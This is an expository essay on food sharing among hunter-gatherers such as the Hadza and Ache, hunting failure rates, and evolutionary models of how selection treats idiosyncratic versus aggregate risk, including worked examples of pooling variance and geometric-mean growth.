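# Food sharing among foragers and the conversion of aggregate into idiosyncratic risk

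## How foragers share food and what risks they face

Hunter-gatherers, or foragers, live mainly on wild plants and animals. They give away much of the food they obtain, to their own children and spouses but also to neighbours and non-relatives. In *Food Sharing*, Gurven and Jaeggi (2015) call this habit a human universal and say that extensive exchange among adults distinguishes it from sharing in other primates. One common explanation is based on how unreliable hunting is. In the best-studied societies, a hunter comes home without game on between 40% and 96% of his outings, so a family that depended on him alone would often go without meat.

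Sharing lets a hunter who killed nothing today eat from someone else's kill. Foragers are also protected by help from kin, visits to partners in distant camps and, in some places, stored food. Each of these practices changes who bears which risk. Risks that strike people separately have different effects under natural selection from risks that strike everyone together, so these practices may also have shaped how willing people are to take chances. The remaining questions are which risks they remove, which they leave in place, and what attitudes to risk selection would favour in people who live this way.

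Much of the evidence comes from a handful of peoples:

- The Hadza live in savanna woodland near Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* puts their number at about 1,000, of whom some 300 still get most of their calories from wild food. The men concentrate on big game.
- The Ache roamed the forests of eastern Paraguay, hunting mammals with bow and arrow and extracting starch from palms, until peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s. They now live in permanent settlements and still go on foraging treks.
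- The Hiwi live on the savannas of Venezuela, where men hunt and women dig roots.
- The Ju/'hoansi, whom older books call the !Kung, live in the Kalahari desert of Botswana and Namibia and take a good deal of small game.
- The Meriam are islanders of the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. Women collect shellfish and catch small fish on lines, while men go after larger sea animals.
- The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia grow plantains and sweet manioc and also hunt and fish, so they are foragers only in part.

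### How often hunters fail

Hadza hunters have the highest failure rate. In *Hunting and Nuclear Families*, Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2001) recorded every large animal that the men of their study camps took over 256 days between 1985 and 1989. The men took 71 animals in 2,076 hunter-days, a hunter-day being one hunter for one day. That is 0.034 animals per hunter-day, or about one a month for each man, which is consistent with the 4% success rate that Gurven and Jaeggi quote.

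The count includes animals the men shot and carcasses they took over from lions and leopards, but leaves out small game, honey and fruit. (*Hadza Scavenging* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones 1988), which reports on overlapping fieldwork, sets the threshold for medium and large mammals at an adult weight of 40 kg.) A man may therefore still eat on a day counted as a failure. *Eat First, Share Later* (Berbesque, Wood and colleagues 2016) found that Hadza men eat while they are out, and that honey supplied 85% of the calories they consumed away from camp. A man who returns empty-handed may have found food, but no more than he could eat himself.

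Each hunter killed an animal about once a month on average, but the camp as a whole got one about every three and a half days (71 animals in 256 days). Dividing hunter-days by days shows that about eight men were hunting at a time. The average animal weighed about 140 kg alive.

In the American tropics, hunters fail on 40 to 65% of outings. The fullest record is for the Ache. *Using Multilevel Models to Estimate Variation in Foraging Returns* (McElreath and Koster 2013) analyses 14,358 Ache hunts by 147 men between 1980 and 2007. On 7,502 of them, or 52%, the hunter brought no game of any size back to camp. The smallest successful haul weighed 40 grams and the median one 5 kg. In the paper's model, the youngest hunters fail more than 80% of the time, an average man of 40 about half the time, and the best men in their thirties and forties only about 30%. Because good hunters go out more often,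 the raw 52% somewhat understates the average man's failure rate.

Gurven and Hill (2009), in *Why Do Men Hunt?*, report daily kill rates of 4% for the Hadza, 27% for the !Kung, 44% for the Hiwi and 50% for the Ache. These rates do not rank the groups by skill, since the Hadza rate is low mainly because Hadza men pursue very large animals. When Hawkes and colleagues arranged for Hadza hunters to go after small prey instead, the men made catches at 12 times the big-game rate, or roughly 0.4 a day, which is close to the South American figures. With snares, they made catches at 40 times the big-game rate. But the small animals brought in much less than 1 kg of meat per hunter per day, against about 5 kg (live weight) from big game. Hadza men could therefore get meat more regularly by hunting small prey, but they would have far less of it.

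### The camp and who gets the food

Forager camps are small. Hadza camps average 30 people, according to recent fieldwork reported in *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping*. Ache bands were about the same size. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* describes some 560 Northern Ache living in 18 to 20 bands in the last decade before contact. Band size also varies as people disperse and gather. *Looking at the Camp* reports that bands living mainly by hunting land animals average about 16 people when most dispersed and 47 when they gather. Hadza camps move every six to eight weeks as people use up nearby resources, and anyone may leave for another camp at any time.

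People leave camp in the morning and bring food back to it. Hadza men usually hunt alone or in pairs, while women go out in larger groups for tubers, berries and baobab fruit. In the dry season both generally stay within an hour's walk of camp, and in the wet season they may go two hours or more. Several hunters search separately on the same day and bring whatever they catch back to camp, where people can divide it. But they all search the area around the same camp, in the same weather.

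In most foraging societies, people share the meat of large animals widely. A household would find it hard to keep a 140 kg carcass to itself, because it can neither eat all the meat nor store it for long in a hot climate. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe the division of meat across the band as largely equal, with small departures for skilled hunters and large families. The departures can be larger, however. Gurven and Hill reexamined the Hadza records and point out that, for the largest animals, the hunter's own family received about 30 kg per kill, while other families received 13.5 kg on average.

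Robson and Robalino add that people share gathered plants much less. This is generally true, but the size of the package seems to matter more than whether the food is a plant. Gurven and Hill report that when a food comes in unpredictably, the owner gives away a larger fraction and more families receive a share. People also share larger packages more widely. Ache and Hiwi women give away about 55% of everything they collect, and men and women among these peoples share packages of equal size outside the family to the same degree. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* reports that among the Agta, foragers of the northern Philippines, most small items circulate within small clusters of closely related households.

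Anthropologists have long disagreed about why men hunt big game and then give most of it away. Some think men do it as insurance and to care for their families, while others think they are competing for status. Anthropologists disagree less about who eats what.

### Risk, variance, correlation and diminishing returns

*Risk-Sensitive Adaptive Tactics* (Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker 1999) defines risk as unpredictable variation in the outcome of a behaviour, with consequences for fitness (roughly, success in surviving and reproducing) or for utility. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which is ignorance of the odds and which experience can reduce, and from hazard, which is a source of harm, such as hunger. An old Hadza hunter may know that he kills about once a month, so he has little uncertainty, but he still faces risk because he can't predict which day he will succeed. Predictable variation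 does not count as risk. Hiwi roots are in season for only four or five months a year, but everyone knows this in advance, so only an unexpected failure of the root season would be a risk.

Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. It is the average of their squared distances from that average. If a gatherer brings home 2 kg of food every day, and a hunter brings home 20 kg one day in ten and nothing on the other nine, both average 2 kg a day. The gatherer's variance is zero, while the hunter's is 0.1 × 18² + 0.9 × 2² = 36. The hunter's standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 6 kg, three times his average catch.

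Correlation measures how far one forager's good and bad days coincide with another's, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Take two hunters who each fail on 60% of days. If their luck is independent, both fail on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of days. At a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 48% of days. If their luck is identical, both fail on 60% of days, and having a partner doesn't help. Gurven and Jaeggi calculate that six such hunters who pool their catches would go without food on only 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of days. This calculation is correct only if the correlation is zero.

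McElreath and Koster found that Ache hunters' failures cluster on particular dates, perhaps because of weather and perhaps because men in the forest help each other with some prey. The day of the hunt accounted for nearly twice as much variation in the chance of failure as differences between hunters of the same age. By their estimate, a man who fails half the time on an ordinary day would fail about 72% of the time on a day one standard deviation worse than usual, and his companions' chances of failure would also rise, each from his own starting point. Seasons can also differ. O'Connell and colleagues recorded 28 medium and large carcasses in 47 days of the late dry season of 1985, and 13 in 44 days of the same season a year later. Camp size varied, so the comparison is rough, but a fall like that affects everyone who eats there.

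Variation in the food supply matters largely because food usually has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less to survival and reproduction than the one before. Suppose the first kilogram a family eats in a day is worth 10 points, the second 5, the third 2 and the fourth 1. A steady 2 kg a day is worth 15 points. Alternating between nothing one day and 4 kg the next provides the same amount of food but averages only 9 points a day, from 0 and then 18. Even a steady 1 kg a day, worth 10 points, is better than the irregular supply, so the family would benefit from giving up half its food in exchange for regularity. Willingness to accept a lower average for less variation is called risk aversion.

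Winterhalder and colleagues argue, however, that when food is very scarce the returns to extra food may increase for a while, since a little more is no use to someone who needs a lot more to survive. A gamble may then be the better choice. They expect most animals to have more food than this most of the time.

### What it means for selection to favour an attitude to risk

A claim that natural selection favours some attitude to risk is a claim about numbers of descendants. A type is all the individuals who carry the same inherited disposition. Suppose that a cautious type and a bold type start out equally common, and that each cautious individual leaves on average 1.02 surviving offspring per generation (counting one parent per child) while each bold one leaves 1.00. The cautious outnumber the bold by about seven to one after 100 generations and by about 20,000 to one after 500, even if nobody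 intends this. Robson and Robalino judge attitudes to risk by how fast a type's numbers grow over many generations (its long-run growth rate), because the type with the highest rate eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

Robson and Robalino write *f(r)* for the number of offspring a person can expect from resources *r*. When each person's luck is independent of everyone else's, the fastest-growing type is the one whose members choose the option with the highest average *f(r)*, which may not be the option with the most food on average. If food has diminishing returns, so that each extra unit adds fewer expected offspring, these people will be risk averse about food but risk neutral about offspring, because only the average number of offspring matters. The calculation is different when the same luck affects everyone of a type at once.

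Robson and Robalino argue that such a preference would be inherited rather than learned because a single life provides too little data to learn from. In their example, one option yields 5/3 offspring on average and another 4/3. A person who tries each once and then sticks with whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, settles on the worse option a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better option avoids this mistake because it reflects the results of a great many ancestors.

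That argument works for conditions that stay the same over many generations. Robson and Robalino show that when conditions change and people can see the change, a type that adjusts its choices outgrows any type that always chooses the same way. They compare this to North American red squirrels, which bred 18 days earlier on average as spruce cones became more plentiful. An evolved attitude to risk could therefore be flexible. A person might inherit a preference for reliable food, learn from older people which foods are reliable, and still take more risks in a hungry month. Finding that members of a society avoid risk does not show whether inheritance, learning or current circumstances are responsible, and sharing is itself one of the circumstances to which people might adjust.

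### Living foragers and ancestral conditions

All the field data here come from people of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, while the argument about selection concerns a much longer past. Gurven and Hill describe contemporary hunter-gatherers as imperfect evidence of how people adapt to different environments, not as relics or exact reflections of that past. *The origins of human cumulative culture* similarly argues that living foragers offer insight into the ancestral way of foraging, though nobody can reconstruct it in full.

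Recent foragers live differently from ancient ones. The Agta trade an estimated 28% of their foraged food by weight, mostly for rice. The Hiwi dig with metal tools, which probably lengthen the season in which roots are worth the effort. Even the Hadza described in *Hadza Men's Follows, 1985–1986* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones, 2024), who got less than 5% of their diet from traded maize and millet, used metal pots and had herders for neighbours. Ancient foragers may also have had more game. In 1988 the same three anthropologists estimated from ancient rainfall that the country around Olduvai Gorge in northern Tanzania may have supported five to eight times as much large-mammal weight roughly two million years ago as Hadza country does now. They called the estimate highly speculative, but if it is even roughly right, the 96% failure rate comes from a landscape with relatively little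 game in the 1980s and cannot simply be assumed for the distant past. Even so, it was probably true then too that big game was hard to catch, a large carcass was more than one family could eat, and hunters who lived together searched the same country.

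## Idiosyncratic and aggregate risk, and why natural selection treats them differently

In the simplest case in Robson and Robalino's account, each person's luck is independent of everyone else's. This leaves out droughts, epidemics and other events that strike many people at once. A type whose members share their luck grows more slowly than a type with the same average number of offspring whose members have independent luck. It can die out even if that average is above one.

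### Two kinds of risk

Risk is idiosyncratic when it affects the members of a given population independently, so that it averages out across them, and aggregate when it affects them all together, so that it doesn't average out. Robson and Robalino compare idiosyncratic risk to people flipping their own coins, and aggregate risk to one giant coin that decides the outcome for everyone. Most real risks lie between the two, and the correlation between individuals' outcomes measures how close a risk is to being aggregate.

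The same event can be an aggregate risk for one population and an idiosyncratic risk for another, so it is necessary to state the population. If a storm keeps a camp of 30 people from finding food, all 30 go hungry together, and the risk is aggregate for the camp. But a continent might have 1,000 such camps, far enough apart for storms to strike them independently, each with a 10% chance of a storm in any week. Storms would then hit about 100 camps a week, and nearly always between 80 and 120, so the share of the continent's people who go hungry would stay at roughly a tenth. For the continent, the storm is therefore very nearly an idiosyncratic risk, even though campmates still go hungry together. The correlation between campmates' outcomes is 1, but for two people picked at random from the continent it is about 0.001, because they have only about one chance in 1,000 of living in the same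 camp.

A drought across the whole continent would be aggregate on both scales. Ecologists similarly distinguish coarse-grained from fine-grained environments (Starrfelt and Kokko 2012, *Bet-hedging*). In a coarse-grained environment, all individuals of a generation experience the same conditions. In a fine-grained one, the generation as a whole experiences the full range of conditions at once, usually because its members live in different places.

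For natural selection, the relevant population is all the members of a type, wherever they live. A drought in one valley is an aggregate risk for a type whose members all live there, but it is close to idiosyncratic for a type spread across thousands of valleys with separate weather. The length of the shock also matters, because selection depends on how many offspring individuals have over a lifetime. A one-day storm hardly changes that number, but a long drought can lower it for a whole generation.

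### Growing by the mean or by the geometric mean

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) worked out the consequences for attitudes to risk. He asked which type would prevail if individuals had to choose among gambles over their number of offspring. In the simplest version, individuals reproduce asexually and live for one generation.

Suppose that each individual's expected number of offspring is either 0.6 or 1.5, with equal chance. The mean is (0.6 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.05.

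If the draws are independent, then among 1,000 individuals about 500 draw the low number and together leave 300 offspring, while the other 500 leave 750. The next generation has about 1,050 members. The type grows by about 5 percent in every generation, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out in a large group. After 100 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, to some 131,000 members.

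Now suppose that everybody's outcome depends on the same draw. The 1,000 individuals become either 600 or 1,500. After one good and one bad generation, in either order, the type has 1,000 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 900 members. This is equivalent to multiplying by √0.9, or about 0.949, in each generation, which is the geometric mean of 0.6 and 1.5. After 50 good and 50 bad generations, about five of the original 1,000 are left.

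Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. Write *N(T)* for the type's size after *T* generations, starting from a single unit. As *T* grows, the long-run growth rate, ln *N(T)* / *T*, approaches:

- ln(½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1.5) = ln 1.05 = +0.049 with independent draws
- ½ ln 0.6 + ½ ln 1.5 = −0.053 with one draw for all

The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average unless all outcomes are the same. Shared risk in offspring per generation therefore always slows growth.

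A type can dwindle even though its mean is above one. Averaged over every possible history, the shared gamble also multiplies the type by 131 in 100 generations, but a few extremely lucky histories account for that average. The type needs at least 56 good generations out of 100 to avoid shrinking, and the chance of that is about 14%. Over 1,000 generations it needs 558, and the chance falls to about one in 7,000.

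Each individual faces the same odds in both gambles, which differ only in whether other members of the type have the same luck. A type that takes the independent gamble outgrows a safe type whose members each have exactly one offspring, but the safe type outgrows a type that takes the shared gamble. This is why Robson concluded that selection favours a type that is less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to correlated risk. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, credit the older mathematics of the two means to Lewontin and Cohen (1969).

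Robson also found that selection may favour a gamble whose good and bad outcomes are both worse. Suppose an independent gamble yields 0.55 or 1.45 offspring with equal chance, and the shared gamble still yields 0.6 or 1.5. Anyone who considered only his own prospects would choose the shared gamble, since both of its outcomes are better. But a type that takes the independent gamble averages 1.00 offspring and keeps its numbers constant, while a type that takes the shared one shrinks by 5% a generation.

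The difference is much larger for catastrophes. Robson and Robalino consider a 1% chance each year of an event that kills 97% of the population. This adds about one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death but lowers the long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. They also cite genetic evidence that, somewhat less than a million years ago, the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 and stayed there for some 100,000 years. If that is right, shared disasters were large enough to matter in human evolution, although such a long episode fits poorly with a model in which each year's luck is independent of the last.

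### Individual variance multiplied by correlation

Real risks are seldom wholly independent or wholly shared, so it helps to have a formula for the cases in between. For a large type, Starrfelt and Kokko split the variance of its average number of offspring into two parts:

variance of the type's average = individual variance × correlation between individuals

The individual variance is the variance of one individual's number of offspring. The geometric mean is then approximately:

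geometric mean ≈ mean − (individual variance × correlation) / (2 × mean)

In the example above, both outcomes lie 0.45 from the mean, so the individual variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. With a correlation of 0, the formula subtracts nothing from the mean, and the type multiplies by 1.05 each generation. With a correlation of 1, it gives 1.05 − 0.2025/2.1 = 0.954, close to the exact 0.949. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives about 1.002, so the type's numbers stay almost constant. A type that takes this gamble therefore spreads if the correlation is below roughly 0.5 and disappears if it is higher.

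A type can therefore protect itself by lowering either the individual variance or the correlation, and it may gain even if its mean falls slightly. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate it with an annual plant that lives through wet and dry years, which are equally common and affect every plant alike. The figures are relative numbers of offspring:

| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Mean | Geometric mean |
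|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed type (44% dry-year plants, 56% wet-year plants) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest mean but outgrows both specialists, because its individual variance is zero. The mixed type does better still, even though a single plant of this type faces almost as much risk as a specialist, since it may be the wrong kind for the year. Its relatives are divided between the two kinds, so the correlation between relatives is only about 0.01 and the type as a whole faces almost no risk.

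By the same formula, a type gains nothing from lower individual variance in offspring number if the correlation is already zero. Starrfelt and Kokko describe a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or one in each of two nests, when each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. Both choices leave one survivor on average, but using two nests halves the variance. If floods strike nests independently, the lower variance gives no advantage in a large population, and selection would act against building a second nest if doing so even slightly reduced the mother's average number of surviving offspring.

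Small populations are a partial exception, because luck does not cancel out completely among a few individuals. Starrfelt and Kokko's rule for independent risk is to subtract the individual variance, divided by the population size, from the mean. This would reduce the value of the independent gamble from 1.05 to 1.0496 in a population of 560, roughly the number of Northern Ache before contact, and to 1.043 in an isolated population of 30. Both reductions are small compared with the effect of a shared draw.

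### From offspring to food

People choose among foods and ways of getting them, and only indirectly among numbers of offspring. Economists usually assume that people judge gambles by expected utility. A person assigns a number, called the utility, to each possible outcome, averages these numbers weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the gamble with the highest average. Economists normally derive this rule from axioms about consistent choice, but Robson derived it from population growth.

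When luck is independent, selection favours the food gamble with the highest average *f(r)*, the number of offspring expected from an amount of food *r*. This is expected utility, with *f* as the utility function. The shape of *f* and the resulting degree of risk aversion depend on biology.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's lifetime offspring depend on their average daily food: 1 kg gives 0.6 offspring, 1.4 kg gives 0.95, 1.6 kg gives 1.05, 2 kg gives 1.2 and 3 kg gives 1.5. A gamble gives each person either 1 kg or 3 kg a day for life, with equal chance, so it averages 2 kg. If the risk is independent across people, the gamble yields 1.05 offspring on average, the same as a sure 1.6 kg. Selection would therefore favour people who give up as much as 0.4 kg a day to avoid it, because food has diminishing returns. If everyone of the same type shares the same draw, the type multiplies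 by only about 0.95 per generation in the long run, and the gamble is worth a sure 1.4 kg, which is 0.2 kg less than when the risk is independent.

*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) gives a general formula for this extra aversion. A standard measure of risk aversion is −*f″*/*f′*, where *f′* is the slope of the curve *f* and *f″* is the rate at which the slope changes. For aggregate risk, the measure becomes −*f″*/*f′* + *f′*/*f*. The added term is positive whenever more food means more offspring, so people should be averse to aggregate risk even when food has no diminishing returns.

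To value a gamble that mixes both kinds of risk, one averages offspring across individuals within each shared state, such as a drought year, takes the logarithm of each average, and then averages the logarithms across states. This breaks the rules of expected utility, because the gamble's value depends on what happens to other people as well as on a person's own odds.

### The continuous-time objection

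These results come from a model in which a whole generation reproduces at once and then dies. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, instead let births and deaths happen at any moment and found that much of the difference disappears.

Suppose a type grows at 1% a year in poor conditions and 5% in good ones, and each condition prevails half the time and affects everyone alike. After *T* years the type has multiplied by e^(0.01 × T/2 + 0.05 × T/2) = e^(0.03T), the same as if it had grown steadily at 3% a year. If each person's luck were independent instead, half the type would be reproducing at each rate at any moment, and the type would again grow at 3%. Selection would then treat idiosyncratic and aggregate risk alike.

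Robson and Samuelson reconcile this with the earlier arithmetic. Multiplying by 0.6 or 1.5 in a generation is the same as growing at a rate of −0.51 or +0.41 per generation. These rates average −0.053, and a type with that steady rate multiplies by 0.949 each generation, as the type with the shared gamble does in the long run. Both calculations therefore give the gambling type the same long-run growth. They differ in the safe alternative, which has a steady factor of 1.05 in Robson's case and a steady rate of −0.053 in Robatto and Szentes's. The disagreement is about which comparison fits the risks people actually faced.

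According to Robatto and Szentes, the difference between idiosyncratic and aggregate risk remains for natural disasters, which kill part of a population at once, but disappears for what they call environmental variations, which raise or lower birth and death rates. In an interview in *How We Face Risk* (Becker 2017), Robatto gave earthquakes and floods as examples of disasters, and changes in the availability of food and water as examples of environmental variations. If he is right, the difference disappears for the risks that foragers share food to reduce.

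However, the result depends on the basic model's assumption that birth and death rates are the same at every age, which fits humans badly because it means a newborn starts reproducing immediately. Robson and Samuelson add a period of childhood. In their example, women start reproducing at 15 and then have 0.1 daughters a year, or roughly three daughters and three sons over 30 years. Because a baby born in good times can't have children for 15 years, doubling the birth rate less than doubles the growth rate. A type whose birth rate fluctuates therefore grows more slowly than one with a steady birth rate at the same mean.

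The loss can be substantial. In their model, with deaths left out, a steady 0.1 daughters a year gives growth of about 4.84% a year. If the rate instead moves between 0.05 and 0.15 for long periods, average growth is about 4.59%. After 1,000 years, this difference would leave the steady type outnumbering the other by about 12 to one. For these figures, they calculate an aversion to shared risk in birth rates of 0.66, on a scale where 0 means indifference and 1 is the value that Robson's logarithmic rule implies. The aversion falls to 0 without childhood and approaches 1 as childhood becomes very long.

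Robson and Samuelson derived exceptions for small, rare shocks that affect only one age. Shared risk to fertility is an advantage at young ages and a disadvantage at older ones. When fertility is high, the population grows faster and contains a larger proportion of young people, so a rise in their fertility applies to more of them. Shared risk to mortality rates is an advantage at every age, because survival falls less and less steeply as the rate rises. If the mortality rate over some part of life is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, average survival is 57%, while a steady rate of 1 gives only 37%. The result can reverse if one describes the same kind of risk as variation in the chance of surviving, as in their simple two-age example.

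If food shortages mainly reduce births among adults of all ages, people should therefore have evolved to be averse to shared food risk. If shortages mainly raise death rates, the prediction is much less clear. Robson and Samuelson argue that food affects fertility more than mortality, but their evidence comes from experiments on animals, often rats, and they acknowledge that the effect in humans is relatively unexplored. The long human childhood makes some extra aversion to shared risk likely, though its size is uncertain. Robson and Robalino conclude that theory alone can't settle the question, and turn to laboratory experiments.

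The models above also assume that luck does not pass from parent to child. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, drop this assumption, since a child may copy a parent's foraging technique and have similar success. In their example, a person has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of no births, and nobody dies. With either idiosyncratic or aggregate risk in continuous time, the population grows at 0.5% a year. If children keep their parents' rate and it seldom changes, growth approaches 5%, because the successful families make up a growing share of the population. Correlation between parents and children thus speeds growth, unlike correlation among people of the same generation. Heller and Robson infer that selection would favour caution about most gambles over food but a liking for long shots with a very large prize.

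### Preferences that depend on other people's offspring

If the harm from a gamble depends on whether others share its outcome, an evolved preference might take other people's outcomes into account. Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, examined individuals who care about their own number of offspring divided by the population average. One extra child is a larger share of the next generation when others have few children than when they have many. These individuals would therefore prefer to do well when others do badly and dislike gambles whose outcome everyone shares.

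An example from Heller and Nehama shows the effect of these preferences. Each individual can choose a safe option that gives 1 offspring or a risky one that gives either 4 or 0.25, with equal probability. Everyone who takes the risk in a given generation gets the same outcome. If everyone plays safe, the population's long-run growth factor is 1 per generation. If everyone takes the risk, it is √(4 × 0.25), which is also 1. But if half choose each option, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so the growth factor is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25.

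People with Curry's preferences would arrive at this division without coordinating. A person who takes the risk when everyone else plays safe can expect 2.125 times the average number of offspring, and so can a person who plays safe when everyone else takes the risk, so people switch to the option that others are avoiding. At an even split, both options give exactly the average, and nobody gains by changing. Curry proved that this kind of equilibrium is unique and gives the highest long-run growth rate.

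Heller and Nehama object that people would have to know what the rest of the population was choosing, which they consider implausible for most of the human past. People can't easily avoid this problem by choosing at random with the right probabilities, because a foraging technique can take years to learn, which makes it hard to divide their time among several. Heller and Nehama propose that people differ in how averse they are to shared risk. The boldest would value a shared gamble at its ordinary mean (2.125 in the example), and the most cautious would value it at its harmonic mean (about 0.47), which gives great weight to bad outcomes. For any safe alternative between these values, some people would take the gamble and others would not.

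In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and Nehama (2021) simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe and a risky option. A population whose members all followed the logarithmic rule lost 2.1% of the best possible growth rate. A population with attitudes spread evenly from indifference to risk up to the harmonic mean lost only about 0.14%. This gain requires the mixture to reappear in every generation. If bold parents had only bold children and cautious parents only cautious ones, each line in the example would have a growth factor of 1, and the gain would disappear. Selection would therefore have to favour a type whose members vary among themselves, like the mixed plants.

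It is also unclear how a forager could tell whether a risk was shared. Robson and Samuelson note that people tend to be more comfortable with risks they feel they control, and suggest that a feeling of control may have served as a rough sign that a risk was idiosyncratic. They do not test this conjecture.

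## What pooling does to a risk

If the hunters in a camp pool their catches and divide them equally, each eats the average catch. The average usually varies less than a single hunter's catch, because some hunters do well on days when others do badly. How much less it varies depends on the number of people in the pool and how closely their good and bad days coincide.

### The pooling formula

Suppose that *N* foragers each bring home a harvest with variance *V*, and that the correlation between any two of them is *R*. The variance of their total harvest has two parts. Each forager contributes *V*, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) / 2 pairs contributes 2*RV*, because two people who do well on the same day push the total further from its average:

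variance of the total = *NV* + *N*(*N* − 1)*RV*

Each person eats one *N*th of the total. Dividing a quantity by *N* divides its variance by *N*², so:

variance of each sharer's intake = *V*(1 + (*N* − 1)*R*) / *N*

For eight foragers with independent luck, the variance is *V*/8 and the standard deviation falls to 35% of a lone forager's. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.39*V* and the standard deviation falls to 62%. Adding more people helps less and less, because the variance approaches *RV* as the pool grows. At a correlation of 0.3, no pool of any size can bring the standard deviation below 55%.

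The table gives the standard deviation of each sharer's intake as a percentage of a lone forager's.

| People in the pool | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 81 | 89 |
| 4 | 50 | 69 | 84 |
| 8 | 35 | 62 | 81 |
| 30 | 18 | 57 | 78 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 55 | 77 |

Pooling can reduce variation by a large percentage and still leave a lot of it. If eight independent hunters each had the Hadza success rate with big game (0.034 animals a day), they would all come home without a large animal on about three days in four. If each succeeded half the time, like the Ache, all eight would fail on only one day in 256.

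A successful hunter's family can keep more than twice as much meat as each other family and still be almost as well insured as under equal division. In a camp of eight families with one hunter each and independent luck, the Hadza shares of 30 kg for the hunter's family and 13.5 kg for each other family would reduce the standard deviation of a family's meat supply to 37% of its value without sharing, compared with 35% under equal division.

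### From scattered fields to shared meat

This way of thinking about food sharing came from the history of farming. For centuries, European peasants worked many small strips of land scattered around their villages, which took extra time and probably reduced their output. In *The Prudent Peasant*, the economic historian McCloskey (1991) argued that they did it to avoid risk, since hail or a flood might ruin one strip and spare another. In 1986 the anthropologist Bruce Winterhalder adapted McCloskey's model to foragers. A peasant who harvests eight plots and a forager who eats from a pool of eight harvests both live on an average of eight uncertain yields, so Winterhalder wrote in *Open field, common pot* that the two subjects share an equation.

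Winterhalder first asked how much a forager could reduce his risk alone by choosing which foods to pursue. His computer simulation gave a forager six possible kinds of food and randomly varied how often he met each one and how long it took him to obtain it. In *Gifts given, gifts taken*, Winterhalder (1997) reports that in one simulation even the lowest-risk diet left the forager below the starvation threshold in 10% of foraging intervals. In *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, Kelly (2013) reports that adding one more food to the diet reduced the standard deviation of the forager's returns by only 8% and lowered his foraging efficiency by 6%, because he spent time on poorer foods.

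The 10% figure may be too pessimistic. Winterhalder tested only six diets, each adding the next-best food to the one before. Bram Tucker examined all 64 possible combinations of the six foods and found several that did better, a criticism that he, Winterhalder and a third colleague later acknowledged. A careful lone forager could therefore have gone hungry less often than the original simulation suggested, though foragers who pool their food don't have to give up efficiency to get the benefits of sharing.

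Winterhalder then turned to sharing and found it highly effective under a wide range of plausible conditions. It failed only when the foragers' harvests rose and fell closely together. Groups of six to eight foragers obtained most of the possible benefit. Small groups are enough because, by the formula, a pool of *N* people removes (*N* − 1)/*N* of the variance that pooling could ever remove, whatever the correlation. That is 83% for six people and 88% for eight. Going from eight to 30 adds only nine percentage points.

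Larger groups also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Kelly notes that a larger group uses up the food around a camp faster, which lowers everyone's average return, and that it becomes easier to eat from the pool without contributing. If a camp kept growing, its members would soon be giving up food for very little extra security.

Kelly also reports that Winterhalder expected foragers to share food when each person's harvest varies a lot and harvests are only weakly correlated, as with big game. If harvests vary a lot but rise and fall together, as when everyone depends on the same salmon run, he expected people to store food, exchange it with outsiders or move away. When harvests are steady, people have little reason to insure each other, although those who collect different foods may still swap them.

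### Sharing does not change the total

Sharing food doesn't change the total amount the camp has each day, so it doesn't change the variance of that total either. This is true of any division, equal or unequal, provided that sharing doesn't change what people catch or how much food spoils.

But equal sharing does change how the variation is spread among people. Take the eight foragers again, with an individual variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.3:

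- If nobody shares, each person's intake has a variance of 100 and the correlation between any two people is 0.3.
- If everyone shares equally, each person's intake has a variance of 38.75 and the correlation is 1, because they all eat the same amount.
- In both cases, the camp's average intake has a variance of 38.75.

Starrfelt and Kokko's rule that the variance of a group's average equals the individual variance times the correlation gives the same result. For a group as small as eight, the correlation has to be averaged over all pairs, including each person paired with himself, which gives (1 + 7 × 0.3) / 8 = 0.3875. Sharing lowers the individual variance from 100 to 38.75 and raises the average correlation by the same factor, from 0.3875 to 1, so their product remains 38.75.

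Sharing makes the members of a camp better off on days when some succeed and others fail, but it gives them no extra protection against a day when everyone fails. It also means that they eat well or go hungry together.

People who share may also hunt differently. Winterhalder points out that foragers who can rely on a pool are free to pursue whatever gives the highest average return, even if it is unreliable. Hadza men's preference for big game over small prey might be an example, although anthropologists disagree about their motives. If sharing encourages people to take bigger gambles, the camp's total will vary more than it would without sharing. The total also falls if some people stop working because they can live off the others. The arithmetic of dividing a given harvest does not include these effects, because they come from changes in what people produce.

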